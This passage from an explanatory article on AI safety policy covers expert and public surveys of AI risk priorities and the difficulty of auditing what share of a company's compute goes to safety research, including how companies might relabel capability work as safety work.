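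Respondents who wanted "more" effort were also comparing it with whatever they thought was happening at the time. Spending on advanced AI risk grew greatly after 2016, yet the proportion who wanted more effort rose, probably because rapid progress in AI made safety seem more urgent. The surveys can't show whether researchers would have been satisfied with 5 per cent of AI research going to safety or wanted a third.

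Surveys give a better idea of experts' priorities when they make experts choose between risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared on the most lists, but only 26.8 per cent of them, followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent), disinformation (22.1 per cent), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (both 21.6 per cent). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5 per cent of the lists, so even the top concern was picked only about twice as often as expected by chance.

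A funder who divided a budget according to these votes would give the leading risk less than 9 per cent, but popularity is a poor guide to funding. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth among the experts' concerns but only 20th when specialists rated each risk's severity. The five-year limit also discourages people from choosing dangers they expect after 2030.

### What the public says

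Public polls on advanced AI risk usually ask whether people agree with a statement. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed with the AI executives' one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be "a global priority". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent agreed. About 40 per cent agreed in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates that used the same wording.

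The 30-point gap is much too large to come from sampling error, but it could reflect the year, the students' backgrounds or how each survey found its participants. YouGov questions people who have signed up to take surveys, so its poll has no response rate comparable to those of the researcher surveys. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for stronger regulation of AI.

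Voters can also call extinction from AI a global priority without giving anything up, since they can say the same about poverty, cancer and crime. Governments would learn more if pollsters asked people to divide $100 of safety funding between preventing fraud, discrimination and loss of control, or to say how much more slowly they would want AI products to improve. The answers would at least be shares, though they would still depend on how the questions described each danger.

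### Why a share is hard to audit

A percentage is easy to announce and remember, but to check it, an auditor has to know what the total includes, what counts as safety, and what period both cover.

Computing power is easier to audit than most resources because chips can be counted. Gan also cites research showing that a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. An auditor with good access could therefore check the 70 per cent minimum for customers fairly well. The company might still get around the rule through its customers, for example by buying back data that an outside firm had generated with its models, which the AI Futures Project would ban.

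The safety minimum is much harder, because a company can relabel capability research as safety research. For example, training an agent to follow long instructions more reliably could honestly count as either. A company that uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety and 20 per cent for this kind of training could report 25 per cent for safety without changing how it uses any of it.

The AI Futures Project would discourage companies from labeling capability research as safety research by requiring them to publish the code and results of everything they count as safety research. A company that mislabeled its work would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the work was published, and would not have to judge its purpose.

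But companies would then have a reason to keep their best models and code out of safety experiments, which would make the results less useful for the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would exempt code that reveals how a model is built, and let researchers ask an auditor for further exemptions. Some safety results are also dangerous to publish. These exceptions are reasonable, but each gives companies another way to hide capability research.

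A share measures the resources put into research rather than the results, even if everyone measures it honestly. A minimum set in computing power gives companies no credit for theoretical work, which needs few chips, and could encourage them to run larger experiments than they need. A minimum may still be a good rule when nobody knows which research will succeed. In Gan's model, a fixed share chosen in advance does almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge of how safety research works, unless that research also speeds up capabilities.

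Regular figures might be more useful than a single target. Anthropic's 6 per cent describes only one week, and people could disagree about what it should include. If the company published the figure every quarter, and its evaluators confirmed that the definition had not changed, outsiders could at least see whether safety's share was rising or falling.
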